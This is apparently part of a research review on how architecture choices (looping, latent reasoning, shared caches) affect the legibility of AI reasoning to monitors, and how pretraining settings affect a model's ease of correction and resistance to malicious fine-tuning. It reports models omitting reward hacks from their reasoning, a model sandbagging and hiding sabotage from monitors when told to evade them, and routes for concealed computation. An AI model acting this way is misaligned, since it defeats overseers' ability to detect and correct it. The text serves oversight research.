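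The table shows how depth grows in other designs. *L* is the number of layers, *D* the length of the list of activations, *T* the number of tokens and *K* the number of rounds of latent reasoning.

| Architecture | Depth grows roughly as |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network that carries activations from token to token | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* |
| Latent reasoning | *K* × *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
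| Lasting memory of activations that the model can read and rewrite | No limit |

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a version that a developer can calculate before training. For an ordinary transformer,

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *D*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *T*⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, 8,192 activations per token and 131,072 tokens, that is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Looping all the layers four times raises it to 20,640, and 1,000 rounds of latent reasoning raise it to more than 5 million. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 by this measure.

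A model's depth depends heavily on which tokens count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues accept a token if the model first learned to produce it by imitating text or other material that people understand. They reject tokens with no human meaning that the developer added later, and ordinary tokens that the model was trained to use as a code for its activations. Normal post-training doesn't change whether a token counts as readable, even when it makes the reasoning garbled. A developer can therefore determine the depth in advance, but a model with low depth could still write illegible reasoning.

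Google's DiffusionGemma shows how much this choice can matter. It revises a block of text over up to 48 rounds, passing lists of numbers along with the tokens between rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can read what passes between rounds. If they can't, its depth is roughly 48 times as great, or 12 to 16 times with the number of rounds it normally uses. Sheffield and colleagues treat the lists as unreadable, although Google's researchers report that they can often work out what the numbers encode.

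Engineering details can matter as much as the overall design for keeping reasoning readable. Transformers store some of each token's activations in a cache for later tokens to read, and a looped model can save memory by reusing the same cache space across loops. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* gives an example with ten loops and cache space for only five. Loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored, so loop 1 of the next token can read a result from loop 6 of the previous one, and information returns to an earlier loop without being written as text. Each token can then add about five loops to the chain of hidden computation, so 1,000 tokens of meaningless filler could conceal a calculation about 5,000 loops long, even though the developer might honestly describe the model as using ten loops.

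### What the new designs gain

Looping mainly saves parameters. Running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as 120 separate layers, with half the parameters. The saving in compute is less clear, because running a layer again takes as much compute as running a new one. *Solve the Loop* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that training a recurrent model can take as much compute as training an ordinary model ten times larger. The paper reports gains in language modelling and reasoning from looped models, but calls models that reason in their activations fragile and hard to train.

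Looping doesn't always improve accuracy. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) reports that, in a test with limited training data, an ordinary 48-layer model scored 66.0 and a looped one scored 63.7 at the same learning rate, though from a single run of each. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, found that when loops are added to a finished model, performance often peaks at some number of loops and then collapses. Training the activations to settle towards a stable state reduced the problem.

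The looped models that research groups have released are small, with 1 to 3.5 billion parameters according to *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026). But a developer can also add loops to a model that is already pretrained. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) describes doing this through further training, with a random number of loops at each step and an average of 4, 8 or 32. A company that promises not to use looping in pretraining could therefore still add it in midtraining.

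At least one leading model appears to use the technique. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reported that OpenAI had looped part of GPT-6 Astra to reduce the compute needed for each prompt. OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, pointed out that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence.

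A factor of two is tiny compared with what latent reasoning would allow. Sheffield and colleagues think it could still be a large change for OpenAI, because the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, which would make Astra two or three times as deep as its predecessors. Ordinary models would take years to deepen that much at their recent pace. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

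### The case for requiring readable reasoning

Monitors do much better when they can read a model's reasoning than when they see only its actions and final answers, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, which also reports that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. In a test in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra monitored another model for sabotage. With a false-alarm rate of 1.5 per cent, it caught 99 per cent of cases when it could see both reasoning and actions, and 54 per cent when it could see only actions.

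In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect chain-of-thought monitoring. Pachocki co-wrote the paper, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, went further in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), which recommends making monitorability a key metric in development and deployment decisions.

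Keeping reasoning in readable text requires no additions to the model and no labels, but the developer gives up whatever savings a deeper architecture would have brought. Judging by the published evidence for looping, that loss is modest, though it could become large if latent reasoning starts to work well at scale.

### What the text leaves out

The main objection is that written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Google measured this for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. In its Gemini 4 Argon safety card, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google describes a small run in which training also put pressure on the reasoning text. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run where training could not see the reasoning,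 mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Most of the unmentioned hacks therefore resulted from a post-training decision that no architecture would have prevented, but the reasoning already omitted about one hack in nine at the start.

Models also need to write out less of their reasoning than they used to. To measure this, researchers have a model answer immediately and find how long a task can be, in human working time, before the model's success rate falls to half. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts this at about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 and probably 15 to 40 minutes for Astra. The Astra figure is rough because Astra scored almost perfectly on ten of the benchmarks, so the researchers added ten imaginary ones with much longer tasks and assumed it would fail them all. Without these, the estimate was 2.5 hours. The scores on individual benchmarks are firmer evidence. From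 GPT-5.5 to Astra, accuracy rose from 39 to 77 per cent on competition mathematics, and from 63 to 100 per cent on chains of lookups, where each answer leads to the next question.

The same researchers tried adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt as filler. This raised Astra's score in competition mathematics by another 12 percentage points. Extra tokens let a transformer do more calculations in parallel, even when the tokens contain no reasoning about the problem. Opaque serial depth doesn't measure this, since it counts only steps that must happen one after another.

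A model might also learn to write misleading reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI judged that models had too little control over their chains of thought for this to be a major risk. By September, its *Safety overview* (2026) said that Astra controlled its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

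That fits the argument from depth, which implies only that a long enough chain of steps has to pass through the text somewhere, not that the text will be complete or honest. A limit on depth is therefore useful against elaborate plans, but much less useful against a bad decision that fits into a single pass. Readers of the Astra estimate disagreed about whether 15 minutes' worth of unseen work is enough to plan an escape.

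Pretraining loss matters as well as architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without writing. Perplexity is another way to express loss (a loss of 2 is a perplexity of about 7.4), so getting better at predicting text reduces a model's need to write its reasoning down. Astra probably differs from earlier models in both loss and depth, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

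### What to publish before changing the architecture

A developer can calculate a model's depth before training it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have released a program that does this in seconds from the model's code, though its figures for Gemma 3 are about 28 per cent higher than careful hand calculations. For a mixture-of-experts design with 11 billion active parameters, the program gave a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, so some efficient designs may reduce depth.

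Different methods of calculating depth give different totals, so Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same method for both. The figure should cover the most loops and the longest text the company will allow in use, along with any shared caches, stored activations or non-text messages between models. Redwood Research, where Sheffield and colleagues did this work, also wants someone outside the company to verify the information.

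A model's depth indicates how much reasoning it could do without writing it down, so the developer also needs to measure how much it actually does. In a pilot, the developer could train an ordinary model and a looped one to the same loss, to separate the effect of the architecture from that of better prediction. Both models would then answer questions without writing out any reasoning, with and without filler tokens. The questions would need enough steps that neither model gets them all right.

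The developer could also post-train both models in the same way and test how well a monitor can read their reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) have released most of OpenAI's test data for this, with code for a score that *Monitoring monitorability* defines as

true positive rate × true negative rate.

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of bad cases and clears 90 per cent of good ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags each case with 50 per cent probability scores 0.25.

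Companies have begun to publish some of the necessary numbers. OpenAI released its history of pretraining loss in November 2026, and Anthropic followed in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks every leading company to publish, as OpenAI has done, how loss relates to the length of task its models can do without written reasoning. If a company plotted its looped and ordinary pilots on the same graph, anyone could see how much unseen reasoning the new architecture adds at a given loss and weigh that against the compute it saves.

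## Training settings that keep a model easy to retrain

Developers have to choose how many tokens to train on, how far each step moves the parameters, and how strongly to pull the parameters back towards zero. They usually pick the settings that give the lowest pretraining loss, but their choice also affects the model's plasticity, which is how well it learns from further training.

Suppose a company finds after pretraining that its model gives dangerous advice about medicines. When the company retrains the model, it may learn the correction slowly or incompletely, which is a lack of plasticity. Or it may learn the correction but get worse at other things, such as arithmetic. Researchers call this forgetting. In either case, the company may have to repeat pretraining or accept the fault.

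### When more pretraining makes the final model worse

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, saved at different points in its pretraining, to follow instructions. Later copies were always better before fine-tuning, but afterwards the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 3 per cent lower on a test of following instructions than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent lower on science questions. Overall, it was no better than the copy trained on half as many tokens (1.5 trillion). Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such reversal up to 3 trillion tokens.

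The researchers' explanation is that the longer a model trains, the more damage a parameter change of a given size does. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give a formula for this:

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × *d*² × *κ*,

where *d* is how far fine-tuning moves the parameters and *κ* is the curvature, or how steeply the loss climbs in that direction. In an invented example, fine-tuning moves two models by 0.2. If the curvature is 5 in one and 25 in the other, the loss rises by 0.1 and 0.5. To limit the second rise to 0.1, the developer could move the parameters less than half as far, but that might be too little to teach the correction. (In Watts and colleagues' tests, the formula usually overestimated the damage.)

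### Too many tokens, or too low a learning rate?

Most developers lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, because smaller steps let the model settle at a lower loss. OLMo-1B's later copies had therefore reached a lower learning rate as well as training on more tokens. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes the difficulty of retraining such models more to the lower learning rate than to the extra tokens. In the simplest kind of training, a model with learning rate *η* can't settle where the curvature is above about 2/*η*, so cutting the learning rate to a tenth allows ten times the curvature. Nobody has proved that language models follow the same rule, but two public models behaved as if they did, because their sensitivity to random changes stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and jumped when it fell.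 In one of them, SmolLM3, forgetting jumped at the same point.

Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The learning rate also can't be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues trained small models from scratch, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run, and the models trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. The learning rate and the number of training tokens probably both contribute.

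The learning rate is the easier setting to change. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained at a constant learning rate with models trained on several schedules that lower it. For each measure, the table shows the difference between the constant rate and the best of the other schedules.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Benchmark points before fine-tuning | Benchmark points after fine-tuning |
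|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| Same, plus 500 billion tokens of midtraining | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The gains are small, and the first could easily be noise, but they are all in the same direction. A developer who wants the lower loss could still save a copy just before lowering the learning rate and return to it if they later find a fault. They would then correct that copy and repeat the final stretch of training.

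Watts and colleagues tried reducing curvature directly with sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step, this method nudges the parameters in the direction that raises the loss, computes the update there, and applies it to the original parameters. This favours parameter values where small changes raise the loss only slightly. The method doubles the compute for each step, so they used it only for a 50-billion-token midtraining phase on a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, which added a little over 1 per cent to the total training compute. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 42.9 on general benchmarks, compared with 43.2 for ordinary midtraining. It then forgot 31 per cent less when fine-tuned on one set of mathematics problems and 35 per cent less when fine-tuned on instructions, but showed no benefit on a set of music data.

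### Weight decay

Another setting, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, studied it in AdamW, a standard training algorithm that makes two changes per step:

*θ*′ = *θ* − *γm̂*/(√*v̂* + *ϵ*)

new *θ* = *θ*′ − *γλθ*.

*θ* is a parameter and *γ* is the learning rate. The first line updates *θ* to fit the data, using running averages of the gradient (*m̂*) and of its square (*v̂*), with a tiny constant *ϵ* to avoid dividing by zero. The second line applies the decay, whose strength is *λ*. With a learning rate of 0.0004 and the usual *λ* of 0.1, a parameter whose gradient was always zero would shrink to 67 per cent of its original size after 10,000 steps, or to 30 per cent with *λ* at 0.3.

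The researchers pretrained models with different values of *λ*, then fine-tuned them on six sets of reasoning problems. The table shows which value worked best.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Lowest pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
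| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The usual estimate is that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a training budget. The last row is the most relevant to models trained for longer than that, though the researchers tried only four values of *λ* there. Raising *λ* from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621. By the scaling-law method described earlier, cancelling that increase would take very roughly 9 per cent more compute. A developer who looked only at pretraining loss would therefore choose 0.1 over 0.3, even though 0.3 gave the better fine-tuned model.

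Han and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 300 to 2,000 examples of safe behaviour, then graded the harmfulness of the models' answers to 100 malicious requests. They report that models pretrained with more decay than usual did better on this test too.

Higher decay may also make a model easier to inspect. Simple probes for the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles were generally more accurate at every layer of models trained with higher decay. The categories were more linearly separable in these models' representations, meaning that they were easier to distinguish along a single direction. Perhaps fine-tuning is easier when the model already has clear categories, but the experiments don't establish this. They do show that changing only the decay changed the results of fine-tuning.

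### Do larger models avoid the problem?

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured how quickly models learn something new, separately from what they forget. They trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting embeddings) on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle many times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, recorded how fast its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

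At first, practice with other languages usually made Vietnamese easier to learn. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly, though the effect was fairly small. Larger models lasted longer, according to

*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.8269,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *T* is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before learning starts to slow. This gives about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Both figures roughly fit Springer and colleagues' results, but the second extends the formula to a model 22 times larger than any it was fitted to. If it holds, it already matters in practice, since Llama-3-8B trained on 15 trillion tokens.

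The three smallest models also slowed down when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so switching languages wasn't the only cause. A falling learning rate doesn't explain the slowdown either, since the researchers kept the rate constant apart from a short warm-up at the start of each block. They looked for warning signs inside the models, such as neurons that had almost stopped responding, but none reliably tracked the slowdown. A developer would therefore have to test for it by training a copy of the model, as the researchers did.

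### Putting the later lesson in early

A developer who knows what a model will have to learn later can mix some of that material into pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* tested this with chemistry, written music and mathematical proofs. The researchers mixed 300 million tokens from one subject into a 200-billion-token pretraining run, repeating them as needed, and then fine-tuned on the same material. For music, this matched the best result of ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning, with 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens. The models also forgot less general knowledge during fine-tuning, because they had less left to learn. On proofs, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way beat a 3-billion-parameter model that saw the proofs only in fine-tuning.

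This could help with a correction the developer expects to make, such as teaching the model new rules about medical advice, but not with a fault nobody foresaw. The early examples also need to be right, since values learned early may persist.

### A small model trained for a long time

Companies train small models far beyond 20 tokens per parameter because small models take less compute to run. The table compares two models that should reach the same loss, according to Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected scaling law.

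| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4 billion | 1 billion |
| Training tokens | 80 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 1,300 |
| Operations to train | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 7.8 × 10²¹ |
| Operations to process one token in use | 8 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁹ |

The smaller model takes four times as much compute to train as the larger one, but it uses 6 billion fewer operations per token once deployed, which makes up the difference after about a trillion tokens. A popular service could process that many quickly. But if fine-tuning can't fix a fault, repeating pretraining also takes four times as much compute.

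At 1.3 trillion tokens, the smaller model is still below the level where OLMo-1B got worse. Extending its training to 3 trillion tokens would take it past that level and more than double the training compute, while lowering the loss by only about 0.02. That seems like a poor tradeoff for a model that will need further training. The developer could find a better stopping point by periodically fine-tuning a saved copy of the model and ending pretraining when the fine-tuned copies stop improving.

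### Learning a task is different from dropping a habit

Most of these studies measure how well a model learns a task, such as solving mathematics problems or reading Vietnamese, not how easily a developer can correct bad behaviour. Han and colleagues came closest by training models to refuse harmful requests, but they didn't first give the models a bad habit to replace. A model could learn chemistry quickly and still go back to flattering its users in unfamiliar conversations. The studies also relied on fine-tuning with examples, so it is unknown whether the same settings help with reinforcement learning.

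A developer could test correction directly by adapting the experiment suggested earlier for values learned in pretraining. The developer would train several small models with different decay and learning-rate settings on a corpus that teaches the same harmless bad habit, such as always recommending one brand of tea, and then compare how many examples each model needs to lose the habit.

### When other people can retrain the model too

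Once a company publishes its model's parameters, easy retraining also helps attackers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that defences against harmful fine-tuning often withstand thousands of examples in their inventors' tests, but only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. It suggests that adding such defences during pretraining might work better.

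One possible defence is to make the curvature so extreme that fine-tuning either stops making progress or ruins the model. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, developed a way to do this to a finished model without noticeably changing its answers. Their method slows fine-tuning on any data, so it would hinder helpful corrections as well as harmful changes. They also proved that a knowledgeable attacker can undo any defence in this broad class by accepting a larger model.

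Overtraining also raises curvature, but it probably doesn't protect a model against malicious fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as quicker both to learn new things and to forget old ones, and Rosati and colleagues found that moderate increases in curvature sometimes sped up fine-tuning. The forgetting matters to a developer making a correction, but it may not matter to an attacker who wants one dangerous skill.

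A company could partly separate the two goals by keeping an easily retrained copy for itself and publishing one hardened against retraining. This is practical because Rosati and colleagues' hardening method takes under 15 seconds on a 20-billion-parameter model. Hardening might stop ordinary users from removing safeguards by accident, but it wouldn't stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues, quoting the International AI Safety Report, point out that nobody can recall a published model, so the company also couldn't correct copies that people had already downloaded.

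Leaving out dangerous knowledge is a more promising way to keep a model easy to retrain but hard to tamper with. Models trained on filtered data, or with a module removed, resist tampering because they lack the information, so they don't need to be slow to learn. But a more plastic model might also learn the missing information faster once an attacker supplies it. In Rosati and colleagues' tests, O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model outlasted the earlier post-training defences at the highest learning rate, but it scored above 60 per cent on a test of hazardous biology after about 126 training steps.

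No study here tested filtering and plasticity together. A developer could do so by pretraining four small models, one for each combination of filtered or unfiltered data and normal or high weight decay, then fine-tuning each on a harmless correction and on the subject the filter removes. If high decay speeds up the correction much more than it speeds up learning the removed subject, the developer can use it in a model meant for publication. If it speeds up both equally, high decay is safer in models whose parameters stay private.
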